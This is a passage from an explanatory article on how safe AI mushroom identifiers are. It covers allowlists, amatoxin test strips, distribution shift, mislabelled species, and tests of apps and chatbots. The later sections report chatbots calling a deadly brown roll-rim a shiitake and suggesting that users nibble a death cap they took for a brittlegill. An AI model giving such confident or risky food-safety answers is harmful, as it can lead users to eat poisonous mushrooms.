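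An *allowlist* names the species that the app may clear and the features required to identify each one. The app refuses everything else by default. A list of ten edible species can be useful even if no one knows how many poisonous ones exist. The app would refuse the fool's webcap, on which the cautious learner described earlier failed, because the mushroom matches nothing on the list.

A developer can also use both lists, clearing a mushroom only if it fits an allowed species and no listed danger. This is how each approach treats a poisonous mushroom:

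| Poisonous mushroom | List of dangers only | Allowlist only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed danger, unlike any allowed species | Rejected | Refused | Rejected |
| Unlisted, unlike any allowed species | Cleared | Refused | Refused |
| Listed danger whose description also fits an allowed species | Rejected | Cleared | Rejected |
| Unlisted, but its description fits an allowed species | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
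| Listed danger, misdescribed so that it fits only an allowed species | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |

The allowlist fails safely in the second row, which is a strong reason to prefer it. It loses that advantage in the last two rows. An allowlist can't protect a forager from a poisonous look-alike mistaken for a listed species.

Some edible mushrooms look like deadly ones. The springtime amanita (*Amanita velosa*) is a prized edible mushroom in California, but Bever and colleagues warn that amateurs may confuse its pure white form with a white variety of the death cap. The deadly western destroying angel is also white, appears in the same season and grows with the same trees. People can also mistake mature poisonous *Amanita* mushrooms for the edible paddy straw mushroom. Leaving these edible species off the list would make the app safer but less useful.

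An allowlist is weaker still if it relies on a classifier that must always name a species. If a classifier trained on 173 species is shown a mushroom from another species, it has to choose one of the 173 names, and that name may be on the allowlist. The classifier needs a way to answer "none of these", and how often it does so correctly must again be estimated statistically. The list can also be wrong if people have misjudged a species' edibility.

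### Testing for the poison itself

A chemical test doesn't depend on the forager's description. Bever and colleagues developed a test strip for amatoxins, the poisons in death caps. The user shakes a small piece of mushroom in liquid for less than a minute and applies some of the liquid to the strip, which gives a result in about ten minutes. A piece the size of a grain of rice is enough, according to the US Department of Agriculture announcement *New Test Identifies Poisonous Mushrooms* (Kaplan, 2020).

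The strip contains antibodies that bind to amatoxins. If the sample has no amatoxins, the antibodies attach to a test line and make it visible. If there is enough amatoxin, it occupies the antibodies and the line doesn't appear. Of the three main amatoxins, α- and γ-amanitin make the line disappear completely at 10 nanograms per millilitre, while β-amanitin requires 2,000.

The strip's cut-off of ten nanograms per millilitre corresponds to about 0.1 micrograms of toxin per gram of dried mushroom. Bever and colleagues put the dose that kills half of people at about 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 7 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person, who would have to eat about 70 kilograms of dried mushrooms at the cut-off to reach that dose. Most amatoxin-containing mushrooms have 2 to 4 milligrams per gram of dried cap, so the strip has a wide margin.

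In a trial of the test strip on 110 dried wild mushrooms from 96 species, all nine specimens of the six species known to contain amatoxins tested positive, and the other 90 species tested negative. In one of the nine, a laboratory analysis found no α-amanitin but found phallotoxins, related poisons that can also trigger the strip at high concentrations. An older test, in which the user rubs mushroom juice on paper and adds acid, gave false alarms in 63 of 335 cases.

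Nine specimens are too few to prove a low miss rate. A strip that missed 28% of such mushrooms would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all nine. The better reason for confidence is the margin between the cut-off and the amount of toxin these mushrooms usually contain.

This makes the test useful alongside an allowlist. If a death cap is mistaken for a springtime amanita, the strip should detect it, however badly the forager described the mushroom. But the forager has to test every mushroom, because a strip used on one specimen can't detect a funeral bell elsewhere in the basket.

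The strip also detects only one family of poisons. It gave no reaction to psilocybin, muscimol or ibotenic acid, which other poisonous mushrooms contain. The pure toxins in the trial didn't include orellanine, the kidney poison in the fool's webcap, or gyromitrin, which occurs in false morels, and there is no evident reason an antibody for amatoxins would detect either. The poisonous fly agaric and the edible porcini both tested negative. Kaplan states that the test can't determine whether a mushroom is edible.

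People can misread the result, too. LabCE's *Rapid Detection Test for Amanitin*, a training page, describes a kit, AMATOXtest, in which two lines mean the sample is negative and one line means it contains amanitin. Home tests for pregnancy and COVID-19 work the other way round, so a forager who reads the strip like a COVID test will conclude from a death cap's single line that the mushroom contains no amanitin.

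## What makes a safety guarantee fail in the field?

A forager who misreads a test strip can be poisoned even though the strip worked. The guarantees in the earlier sections can fail in a similar way, with no mistake in their proofs, because they rest on premises about the world:

- New mushrooms come from the same source as the ones the developer used for testing.
- The labels on those mushrooms are correct.
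- The description includes whatever separates the poisonous species from the edible ones.

A conformal limit on the miss rate depends on the first two conditions. Without the third, the limit is still valid, but the classifier can meet it only by rejecting many edible mushrooms. A veto depends most on the third, because it can't act on a danger sign that nobody recorded.

### Foragers who move, and mushrooms that move

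In 1988, three people from Laos ate death caps they had picked on a street in Canberra, mistaking them for paddy straw mushrooms (*Volvariella volvacea*), which are common in South-East Asia. All three recovered, according to Trim, Lepp and colleagues (1999), in *Poisoning by Amanita phalloides ("deathcap") mushrooms in the Australian Capital Territory*. Two other people died after a New Year's Eve dinner in the same city. They were believed to have made the same mistake, according to a news agency report repeated in The World's *2 dead in Australia after eating toxic Death Cap mushrooms* (2017).

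The Australian National Botanic Gardens know of the same confusion in New Zealand and the United States. South Australia's health department, SA Health, specifically warns new Asian migrants and international students about it in *Mushroom poisoning*.

These foragers had probably learned a rule that worked well at home. But safe meals in Laos, no matter how many, are evidence only about the mushrooms that grow there. Many patients in the California outbreak of 2025–26 also relied on experience from other countries. Brandecker and colleagues list Spanish, Mixteco, Mam, Ukrainian, Russian and Mandarin among the patients' languages.

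People confuse the death cap with different edible species in different places. In Europe these include the green-cracking russula, the yellow knight and the parasol, according to *Medical error in treatment of Amanita phalloides poisoning in pre-hospital care*. A classifier trained to tell the death cap from those three may not have been trained to tell it from a paddy straw mushroom. A useful feature can also fail where the lookalikes are different. The cup at the base of the stem distinguishes a death cap from a field mushroom, which has none, but paddy straw mushrooms have a cup too.

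The poisonous species also spread to new places. Death caps are native to Europe and probably reached the United States in contaminated soil. They were first reported in Canberra in 1961 and were widespread there by 1999. They grow mainly with oaks, but Trim and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that they had begun to grow with eucalyptus trees. A classifier that had learned to associate death caps with oaks would be more likely to classify one growing under a eucalyptus as safe.

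The mushrooms people show to an app depend on what they hope to eat as well as on what grows in the woods. In Spain, spring poisonings from the death cap and its close relatives are about ten times as common in regions where foragers pick similar edible species at that time of year, according to *Amanita Section Phalloideae Species in the Mediterranean Basin*.

### How a 1% miss rate becomes 30%

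Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 poisonous mushrooms from one region. Ten belong to a species that closely resembles a popular edible one, and the classifier misses six of them. It misses only four of the other 990. In a second region, half of the poisonous mushrooms that people pick belong to the look-alike species. The classifier is exactly as good at recognising each kind as before:

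| | Share missed | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike species | 60% | 6 of 10 | 300 of 500 |
| Other poisonous species | 0.4% | 4 of 990 | 2 of 500 |
| All poisonous mushrooms | | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 302 of 1,000 (30%) |

If one in ten mushrooms in each region is poisonous, and the classifier clears 80% of the edible ones, the chance that a cleared mushroom is poisonous rises from one in 721 to one in 25.

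A developer who knows how far the mix of poisonous species can change can calculate an upper limit on the miss rate. If no species becomes more than five times as common among the poisonous mushrooms, the miss rate can't rise more than fivefold, because each species contributes at most five times as many misses. In the example, the look-alike became 50 times as common, so the limit is 50%, compared with an actual miss rate of 30%. The limit assumes that the classifier misses the same share of each species everywhere. It also doesn't cover species that were absent from the first region, and the classifier might miss every specimen of those.

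### Tests on species the classifier hasn't seen

The usual random splits of the 1987 and Secondary data can't measure how a classifier handles new species, because they put the same species in both the training and test sets.

The remedy is to hold out whole species. This is difficult with the 1987 records because they don't name their species. It would be easier with the Secondary data, because Wagner and colleagues published their program and the table of 173 named species from which it generates the records. Nobody seems to have published such a test on either data set.

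A small study of photographs comes closest. In *Using deep convolutional neural networks to classify poisonous and edible mushrooms*, Zhang, Zhao and Li (2022) collected 450 pictures of Chinese mushrooms from the internet, each of a different species. They took four networks already trained on ImageNet's general photographs, trained them further on 360 of the mushroom pictures, and tested them on the other 90. Every test picture therefore showed a species absent from those 360.

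The best network had an accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 53.3% for calling every picture poisonous. It caught 75% of the 48 poisonous mushrooms, which Zhang, Zhao and Li describe as high, but it called the other 12 edible. Another network missed only eight, but its accuracy was lower, at 68.9%.

The published rates imply that the best network labelled 44 mushrooms as edible, 12 of them (27%) poisonous. The study can't show how much of this error is due to the species being new, because it used very few training pictures and made no comparison with new pictures of familiar species. With only 90 test pictures, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 65% to 84%.

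*FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024), the collection of Danish records whose cost-sensitive test appeared earlier, offers a much larger test. It splits the records by date, so that developers train classifiers on observations up to the end of 2021, adjust them on those from 2022, and test them on those from 2023. This is closer to how an app works, since its users photograph mushrooms after its training has ended.

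The training set has 246,884 observations of 2,829 species. One version of the 2023 test includes only those species. Another adds 1,706 observations of about 1,000 species that are not in the training set, which make up 3.4% of its total. A classifier that always names a species from its training set must get all the added observations wrong, however well it recognises the other species. The share of observations from species outside the training set might be different for foragers, who photograph fewer obscure fungi than the naturalists who contribute to the Danish records.

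On familiar species, the best network named 75.3% of the 2023 test correctly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 44.5% when every species counted equally, so the network did much worse on rare species than on common ones. There is no matching result for a random split, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the passage of time reduced accuracy.

### When "edible" is the wrong label

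People in much of Europe ate the yellow knight (*Tricholoma equestre*) until the 1990s. Then doctors in France and Poland linked it to rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, in people who had eaten large amounts several days in a row, three of whom died. Doctors in Lithuania later reported four similar cases and another death. *Toxic Potential of Traditionally Consumed Mushroom Species* (Nieminen and Mustonen, 2020) reviews the dispute that followed.

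Nobody has identified a poison in the yellow knight that would explain these cases. Mice showed signs of muscle damage after eating it, but at doses equivalent to a person eating 0.67 to 1 kilogram of fresh mushrooms a day, and porcini and chanterelles had similar effects. A Polish study reported no harm to people and concluded that the mushroom is edible in reasonable amounts. Other specialists maintain that the mushroom is the only possible cause of the illnesses. The patients may also have eaten related species that only a genetic test can tell apart.

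Nieminen and Mustonen conclude that mushrooms indistinguishable from safe yellow knights have very probably poisoned people, and that the risk isn't worth taking. For an app, this advice seems right however the dispute is resolved, because wrongly calling a disputed species edible could do far more harm than wrongly calling it poisonous.

Other labels have changed. The brown roll-rim (*Paxillus involutus*) belongs to a genus once considered edible but now linked to several deaths, apparently from eating the mushrooms raw. People can keep a guide long after such a change, and *Mushroom hunting and consumption in twenty-first century post-industrial Sweden* warns that relying on an old one can be dangerous.

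A classifier trained on labels from an outdated field guide will repeat the guide's mistakes, and more examples labeled the same way will only make it more confident. The test won't reveal the problem if its labels come from the same guide. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 poisonous mushrooms belong to a species that the guide lists as edible. The classifier misses 1% of the other 980, or about ten, and classifies all 20 as edible. The measured miss rate is 1%, but the true rate is about 3%.

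Sometimes no single label is right for everyone. In 2004, 17 people in Japan died of acute brain disease after eating angel's wing (*Pleurocybella porrigens*), a mushroom often eaten in Asia. Most were dialysis patients with chronic kidney failure. A picture of the mushroom would not have shown whether the person eating it was at risk.

Safety also depends on how a mushroom is stored and cooked. Finns harvest the rufous milkcap (*Lactarius rufus*) commercially and eat it after boiling, while North American guidance treats it as poisonous. In a Polish study that identified mushrooms from their spores, 400 of 457 poisonings involved species that guides call edible. Many of these cases were probably stomach upsets from poor storage or cooking, which can make people ill even when the label "edible" is correct.

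Label errors are easier to repair if the classifier names the species and the app looks up its edibility in a separate table. If mycologists change their minds about a species, the developer changes one row. A classifier that learned only "edible" and "poisonous" would need retraining on relabelled examples. The table could also mark a species as disputed, or as safe only after boiling, and the app could refuse to call either kind safe to eat.

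### What a photograph leaves out

A photograph doesn't capture a mushroom's smell or its spore print, which can take up to 24 hours to make, and it often leaves out the base of the stem. The death cap's cup is usually underground, so a forager who cuts the stem, or photographs the mushroom where it stands, may never see it.

Suppose death caps and white field mushrooms look the same in a picture taken from above, and 5 of every 100 mushrooms that look like this are death caps. The best any classifier can do from the picture is give each one a 5% chance of being poisonous. A larger network or a million more pictures would only make that estimate more precise. The same limit applied earlier to the cautious learner, when a field mushroom and a funeral bell had identical descriptions.

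Asking the user about the cup would help. Suppose users who dig up the mushroom report a cup for 90% of death caps and, by mistake, for 1% of field mushrooms. The share of death caps would then fall from 5% of all mushrooms to 0.53%, or one in 189, of those reported to have no cup. If users also made a spore print and read it correctly 99% of the time for both species, the share among mushrooms that passed both checks would fall to about one in 18,600.

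That is still far from one in a million, and the second step assumes that mistakes about the cup and the spore print are independent, though a user in a hurry may well get both wrong.

In two separate California poisonings involving five people, however, experts identified western destroying angels from photographs the patients had supplied. But they knew that the mushrooms had just put people in hospital. Confirming that a suspect mushroom is poisonous is easier than deciding that an unknown one is safe, because that requires evidence against every poisonous species it might be.

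### Can an app notice that a mushroom is unfamiliar?

An app could refuse to answer when a mushroom doesn't resemble its training examples. Picek and colleagues tested three ways of scoring how familiar a photograph is. The first uses the highest probability the classifier gives to any species, and the second uses the highest raw score before conversion to probabilities. The third measures how far the photograph's internal features are from the average for the nearest species.

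The best system, which used raw scores, had an AUC of 83.9% for telling known species from unseen ones.

A second measure fixes the system's success on one group at 95% and reports its success on the other. The best result was 36.9%, from a different network. The paper doesn't state which group the 95% refers to, but either reading is bad news for a forager:

| What the 95% means | Known species the app still answers | Unseen species that slip through |
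|---|---|---|
| It recognises 95% of known species as known | 95% | 63.1% |
| It recognises 95% of unseen species as unseen | 36.9% | 5% |

On the first reading, about 1,080 of the 1,706 observations of unseen species would get past the check. On the second, only about 85 would, but the app would give no answer for almost two-thirds of the mushrooms from species it was trained on.

These are baseline results from 2024, and newer methods may do better. The averages may also overstate performance on the cases that matter most. An unseen species is easy to flag when it looks like nothing in the training data, but a deadly one that closely resembles a familiar edible species is harder to flag.

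### Reweighting the held-out mushrooms

A developer who knows the new mix of species can recalculate the miss rate without collecting new mushrooms. Each held-out mushroom gets a weight equal to its species' share in the new region divided by that species' share in the old one. In the earlier example, the ten look-alikes each get a weight of 50 and the other 990 mushrooms a weight of about 0.5. The weighted miss rate is 30%, so the developer would discover the problem before releasing the app in the second region.

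But the estimate now depends almost entirely on ten mushrooms. With six misses out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the look-alike's true miss rate runs from 26% to 88%. The overall miss rate in the second region could therefore be anywhere from about 13% to 44%.

A common formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 1,000 held-out mushrooms are equivalent to only about 40 equally weighted ones, and even the conformal method needs 99 for a limit of 1%.

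Reweighting also can't help with a species that has no held-out specimens, because there is nothing to reweight. And the developer has to know what people in the new region will pick, which a survey of what grows there doesn't fully reveal.

A cruder precaution is for the app to call mushrooms safe to eat only in the region and season where the developer tested it. Travellers outside that region would get no answer, which is what they need if their own foraging experience also comes from elsewhere. The mix of species could still change within the region. In a FungiTastic subset covering six groups of mushrooms, about 20 of the 215 species in the training data don't appear in the 2023 test data, even though the records come mostly from one small country.

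### Watching for errors after release

Counting poisonings is the most obvious way to monitor an app, but a poor one, because somebody has to fall ill before the developer learns anything. Many cases also never reach the developer. If one in five does, the first report comes, on average, with the fifth poisoning.

Doctors can miss the cause too. In five of the seven Canberra cases, the hospital didn't diagnose the poisoning at the first visit. One patient, a 46-year-old man, was so sure he hadn't eaten death caps that the hospital treated his dehydration and sent him home. He came back two days later with liver and kidney failure and died. A mycologist then identified the mushrooms from stalks the patient had thrown in a rubbish bin. A wrong "edible" from an app could give patients and doctors the same false confidence.

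A good reporting system can react quickly. In California, the first two patients fell ill around 12 November 2025, and the poison control system learned of them on 18 November. By 29 November it knew of 11 suspected cases, more than twice its usual number for a whole year, and a statewide health advisory followed on 5 December. Another 28 cases were reported between the end of November and mid-March. An app's owner could act faster than a health department by switching off all "edible" answers within minutes of the first warning.

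It is better to have experts check a random sample of the mushrooms the app clears, before anyone eats them. In the second region of the earlier example, where one cleared mushroom in 25 is poisonous, checking 73 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one poisonous mushroom. In the first region, where the risk is one in 721, the same chance requires checking about 2,160. These checks can quickly reveal a large failure, but they can't confirm that the risk is as low as one in a million.

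The developer could also watch for changes in how often the app names each species. A sudden rise in identifications of "paddy straw mushrooms" in Canberra would be a warning even if nobody had fallen ill. An expert would still have to examine some of the mushrooms to tell whether they were death caps.

Once monitoring has revealed a new dangerous species, the developer may have only a few photographs of it. When Picek and colleagues tested classifiers on species with at most four training observations, the best method identified the correct species only 21.8% of the time. A rule that blocks the edible look-alike everywhere would take effect sooner than retraining, though it would also reject real specimens of that edible species.

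### Asking for more than a picture

Extra information helps only if it wasn't already in the photograph. In the same study, a program generated a description of each photograph, and a second classifier used the descriptions as input. Combining this text classifier's scores with those of an image classifier raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on the six-group subset but lowered it by 1.2 points on the full data.

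Information from outside the picture helped more. On the six-group subset, adding the habitat raised another network's accuracy by 2.3 points, adding the material the mushroom grew on raised it by 1.2, and adding the month raised it by 0.9. Together, the three raised accuracy by 3.6 points and the average F1 score across species by 7.5, which suggests that rarer species gained more.

These are improvements in naming species, and the study doesn't report how many false-edible errors they prevented. Habitat and season are also among the features most likely to change when an app is used in another country. The cup at the base, the smell and the spore print are features of the mushroom itself, so they are probably safer to ask for, provided the app treats "not sure" as a reason to refuse.

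## How safe are the mushroom identifiers people use?

Foragers can send a photo of a mushroom to a dedicated identification app or a general chatbot. Both usually answer with a species name, and the user or the app then looks up whether that species is edible. Most tests therefore measure how often the name is right. This is only a rough guide to safety, because some wrong names are harmless while others can lead someone to eat a deadly mushroom.

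### Tests of the apps

In the broadest recent test, published in *npj Science of Food* in 2026, researchers gave 12 identification tools more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, according to the news report *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Many mushrooms in a wood are young, atypical or only partly in view, and the tools had more trouble with these, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz also reports in *Aplikace na houby v telefonu se v testech umí splést*.

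Neither account gives separate results for poisonous species, so the miss rate remains unknown. The test also had only about two photographs per species. If the best tool failed on 15 of 100 pictures, its true failure rate on such pictures could plausibly be from 9% to 23%. Choosing the best of 12 tools after seeing the results tends to overstate that tool's accuracy.

The way apps present their results adds to the danger. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* explains that an app computes a ranked list of probabilities but shows the user a single name. Someone who reads "field mushroom" can't tell whether the app gave the death cap a probability of 0.1% or 40%.

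In an earlier study, *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) tested three apps on pictures of 78 specimens sent for identification to the poisons centre and the botanic gardens in Victoria, Australia, in 2020 and 2021. An expert mycologist confirmed each species, and three researchers tested each app independently. The most accurate app, Picture Mushroom, correctly identified 49% of all the specimens and 44% of the poisonous ones. The weakest identified only 30% of the poisonous ones. According to iDNES.cz, Picture Mushroom misidentified death caps twice and iNaturalist did so once.

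The best tool's success rate was 49% in the older study and about 85% in the newer one. Apps have probably improved, but we can't tell by how much from these figures because the studies used different pictures. Specimens that reach a poisons centre may be unusually hard to identify. Nearly half of the roughly 400 mushroom calls the Victorian centre took in 2025 involved children under five, who pick whatever grows in the garden.

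An app that names 44% of poisonous mushrooms correctly does not necessarily call the other 56% edible. Mistaking a death cap for a destroying angel, for example, is harmless because both are poisonous. To measure the danger, a tester has to count how many of the wrong names are edible species.

### Chatbots that had to name a species

Quesma, a software company, did this for chatbots in September 2026. The first of two tests reported on its blog used 1,040 photographs of 55 species from FungiTastic, the collection of Danish records described earlier. The species came from an official list of mushrooms that may be sold in Poland and a Wikipedia list of deadly ones. Most species had 20 photographs, but some rare ones had fewer. Each model had to return only the five most likely Latin names for a photograph, so it could not add a warning.

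Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was the most accurate, naming the correct species as its first guess 64% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 61%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53%. Both Gemini models mistook around 12% of the poisonous mushrooms for edible species. This miss rate was over a third for Qwen3.8 27B, a much smaller model that people can run on their own computers. For Grok 4.6 it was 28%, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Chatbot říká, že je houba jedlá. Vážně byste mu věřili?* (October 2026). Muse Spark 1.2 had a low miss rate only because it often declined to guess.

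Suppose one mushroom in ten is poisonous, and a model mistakes 12% of poisonous mushrooms for edible ones but recognises every edible mushroom. One in 76 of the mushrooms it clears will then be poisonous. If it also rejects some edible mushrooms, that proportion will be higher.

The danger varied greatly between species. These are averages over all the models for five deadly ones:

| Deadly species | Named correctly | Taken for an edible species | Edible species named, for example |
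|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette, ochre brittlegill |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft, velvet shank |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | White dapperling, fairy ring champignon |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller, field mushroom |

The models identified the fool's funnel correctly six times as often as the fatal dapperling, but they also mistook the fool's funnel for an edible species more often. About half of their answers for the fatal dapperling were other poisonous or inedible species, which would have kept a forager safe. For the edible hornbeam bolete, only 9% of their answers were correct, but 73% were other edible species.

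A model's overall miss rate therefore depends on which species the tester includes. Quesma weighted 19 poisonous species almost equally, including ergot, which grows on grain, and the easily recognised fly agaric. If a model with a 12% miss rate never mistook either of these for an edible species, its miss rate on the other 17 would be about 13.4%.

Some of the labels are also disputable. The yellow knight was on both of Quesma's lists because Poland allows its sale while other countries consider it deadly. The test counts it as deadly. It makes up about one in 19 of the poisonous photographs, so its label can change a model's miss rate by at most five or six percentage points.

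Quesma published these results in a company blog post, not a reviewed study, but it released the code, the list of photographs and every answer, so anyone can check them. The photographs are public, so some may have been in a model's training data, which would make its score too high. Each model received only one photograph, while the Danish recorders' experts sometimes had DNA evidence as well. Telling the models that the photographs came from Denmark didn't help.

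Training for the task seems to help more. The winning entry in the FungiCLEF 2023 competition was trained with a penalty for missing poisonous species, and it had a miss rate of 5.3% on Danish photographs. The comparison is loose because the competition had a different mix of species.

### When the chatbot can answer freely

In its second test, Quesma gave nine models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and asked an ordinary question about what the mushroom was. The models could answer in any form, because people don't normally ask a chatbot for a list of Latin names.

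The models were no better at identification, but nearly all their wrong answers came with a warning. Only one of 3,240 answers named an edible species without a warning, when Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a brown roll-rim, which can kill, as a shiitake. Quesma also lists as serious two errors by Claude Fable 5.1 on the chestnut dapperling and two by Claude Sonnet 5 on the yellow knight, whose safety is disputed, although these answers included some caution.

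When they no longer had to guess, most models still named about as many species correctly. Quesma reports three larger falls: from 54% to 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 36% to 28% for Claude Opus 5, and from 25% to 17% for Claude Sonnet 5. Astra's fall is probably overstated, because its 54% matches its score on all 1,040 photographs in the first test, including edible species, while its 32% covers only the 360 poisonous ones. The earlier figures for Opus and Sonnet probably cover only the poisonous photographs, since they differ from those models' scores on the full set (44% and 32%). Both models therefore seem to have scored seven or eight points lower on the poisonous photographs than on the full set. If the same was true of Astra, its score fell from about 46% to 32%.

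Caution may explain some of this fall, since a model that can answer freely may name only a genus, such as *Russula*, when it isn't sure of the species. GPT-6 Astra also asked for more evidence, such as the underside of the cap, a spore print or the habitat, every time its guess was wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash named twice as many species correctly but asked for more evidence in only 81% of the cases it got wrong.

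A user could treat such a request as a refusal to answer and trust only the answers that come without one. The last two columns below, calculated from Quesma's rounded figures, estimate how this would work. They count every answer without the correct species as wrong.

| Model | Correct species | Asks for more when right | Asks for more when wrong | Answers without asking | Share of those that are wrong |
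|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% | 50% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% | 15% | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 74% | 91% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 51% | 87% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 67% | 95% | 12% | 30% |
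| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% | 15% | 22% |

By this measure, Astra is so cautious that it would give a usable answer for only about 14 of the 360 photographs. GLM-5.3 Flash, the cheapest model in the test, does better, with about 51 usable answers and no errors. But with only 51 answers, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%. The wrong answers in the table also include harmless confusions between poisonous species, so the table can't show the risk of being poisoned.

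For someone who wants to eat the mushroom, Astra's behaviour still seems the better of the two extremes, since a poisoning is much worse than a visit to an expert.

### Does a warning protect the user?

A warning works only if people act on it, and nobody seems to have measured how many do. If a chatbot mistakes 12% of poisonous mushrooms for edible ones and nine in ten users obey the warning, 1.2% of the poisonous mushrooms people show it will still end up in a meal. If only half obey, 6% will.

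Most people might not obey the warnings, partly because chatbots give them so often. In the examples Quesma printed, correct answers carried much the same warnings as wrong ones. A forager who has checked 20 of a chatbot's answers against a field guide and found them all correct has also read 20 warnings that turned out not to matter. The warning on the next answer will look much the same, even if that answer is wrong.

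The rest of the answer may also undercut the warning. Most of the printed answers begin with a name and a list of features that support it. For the brown roll-rim, several models explained that the cracked brown cap was typical of shiitake, then advised the user not to rely on a photograph when deciding whether to eat the mushroom. The user reads this warning, which could apply to any mushroom, after already being given a name and reasons to believe it.

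Some of the advice was risky. Several models mistook a death cap photographed from above for a brittlegill (*Russula*), a genus that experienced foragers sometimes test by tasting. Two of these models warned against eating the mushroom but suggested nibbling a tiny piece and spitting it out.

The better answers were more specific. For a photograph of a fool's funnel growing in grass, one model listed the deadly species as a strong match, described how its smell and spore print differ from those of edible look-alikes, and concluded that the user should treat the mushrooms as poisonous. Naming the specific danger seems more likely to change a user's mind than a general remark about photographs, though this too is untested.

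Warnings often tell users to check the identification themselves, but many can't. The people most likely to need an app know little about fungi, so they are the least able to notice when it is wrong. In a German survey, *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, participants correctly identified an average of two out of 12 local species and judged edibility correctly for 36%. One in ten couldn't name any species of fungus.

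Asking a second chatbot doesn't help much either, because chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. Of the eight answers Quesma published for the brown roll-rim, five named shiitake, two the scaly sawgill and one the shaggy parasol, all of which Quesma counts as edible. When the models disagree, the user at least knows that something is wrong. Volny.centrum.cz reports that a Polish website gave six photographs to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and all four agreed on only one photograph, of a young parasol mushroom. The testers found Grok the most convincing and the least cautious.

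An app's store listing can weaken its safety warnings. On the App Store, the listing for *Mushroom Identifier & Forage* offers to "Instantly identify if it's safe to eat with AI". The listing for *Mushrooms* calls the app an indispensable reference for mushroom pickers, then cautions them not to eat anything identified solely by a photograph. A third listing is much clearer, stating that the app isn't a foraging guide and can't tell anyone whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

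A developer can also remove the warnings. Many apps need an answer short enough to fit on a screen, so a developer who builds one on a chatbot may ask it for only the mushroom's name, as in Quesma's first test. The user gets the same errors without the warnings. Quesma argues that the developer is then responsible for communicating the risk.

### Poisonings after an app's advice

In July 2026, a Chinese family went hiking and picked mushrooms that resembled *Termitomyces*, a popular edible kind. They checked them with an AI identification app, which labelled them non-toxic, so they cooked and ate them. Global Times' *Boy almost dies after family eats poisonous mushrooms*, which relays a report by China News Service, states that the parents and their nine-year-old son began vomiting soon after the meal. The boy's mother made him drink salt water to bring the mushrooms up, and he felt a little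 better and went to bed. By the early hours all three were vomiting again and went to hospital. The boy developed acute liver failure and a brain disorder caused by it, but recovered after eight days.

The report doesn't name the app or the species, or mention whether the app displayed a warning. The family had doubts about the mushrooms, and the app's answer removed those doubts, which is the opposite of what a safety check should do.

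A patient at IKEM, a Prague hospital, had eaten a death cap because an app recommended it as edible. Eva Kieslichová, head of the hospital's intensive care department, described the case in ČT24's *Aplikace označila jedovatou muchomůrku za jedlou. Lékaři varují před houbařením s AI*. The report omits the date, the app's name and the outcome. Hunter (2024) reported in the *Washington Post* that an Ohio man became seriously ill in 2022 after an app misidentified poisonous mushrooms. Hodgson and colleagues write that they had seen poisonings increase after apps identified poisonous species as edible, which was one reason for their study.

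These cases prove that people eat mushrooms on an app's advice, which tests with photographs can't do. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because some patients never mention an app and some doctors never ask. Nobody counts how many mushrooms people check with apps, either. According to *Automatic Fungi Recognition*, Picture Mushroom, Mushroom Identificator and a third app each had more than a million downloads on Google's app store by October 2021. But a download may lead to hundreds of identifications or none, and most users may never intend to eat what they photograph.

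The total number of mushroom poisonings isn't enough to judge how safe identifiers are. The Czech poison centre handled 546 consultations about mushrooms during one September and October, up from 326 in the same months a year earlier. Its head doctor told ČT24 that foragers had begun asking AI both to identify mushrooms and to recognise the symptoms of poisoning. Either this or a good year for mushrooms could explain the rise. Yet the centre had recorded no severe death cap poisoning that season, and IKEM, which usually admits about five critically ill patients each autumn, had not yet admitted any.

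Over the past six years, between 122 and 281 people a year were admitted to Czech hospitals after eating mushrooms, according to volny.centrum.cz. The totals vary too much from year to year to reveal a handful of poisonings caused by apps. The site also reports finding no confirmed Czech case of someone eating a mushroom on the advice of a chatbot, as distinct from an app.

Even a complete count would leave out the poisonings that apps prevent. Foragers made mistakes long before they had apps. Claypool's *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation* cites some 133,700 mushroom poisonings in US records over about two decades from 1999, of which 52 were fatal. Experienced foragers make mistakes too. iDNES.cz describes an older Czech couple, both experienced, who overlooked a poisonous panther cap among their edible blushers, and the woman went to hospital. They hadn't used an app,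 which might have caught the mistake.

Whether apps do more harm than good therefore depends on what their users would otherwise have done. An app that recognises death caps even half the time reduces the risk to a forager who is about to eat one anyway. But an app that calls an unfamiliar mushroom edible can only increase the risk to a beginner who would otherwise have left it in the wood. Doctors worry more about the second case, and the Chinese family seems to have been somewhere between the two.

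### Official advice, and safer uses

Dimitrova and colleagues report that ANSES, the French food safety agency, tells people not to eat mushrooms they have identified only with a smartphone app. They add that an app's reassurance could lead someone to delay seeing a doctor after eating a mushroom, but they don't measure how often this happens. The health department in Victoria goes further. It warns people not to pick wild mushrooms anywhere in the state and recommends buying mushrooms from a supermarket or greengrocer instead.

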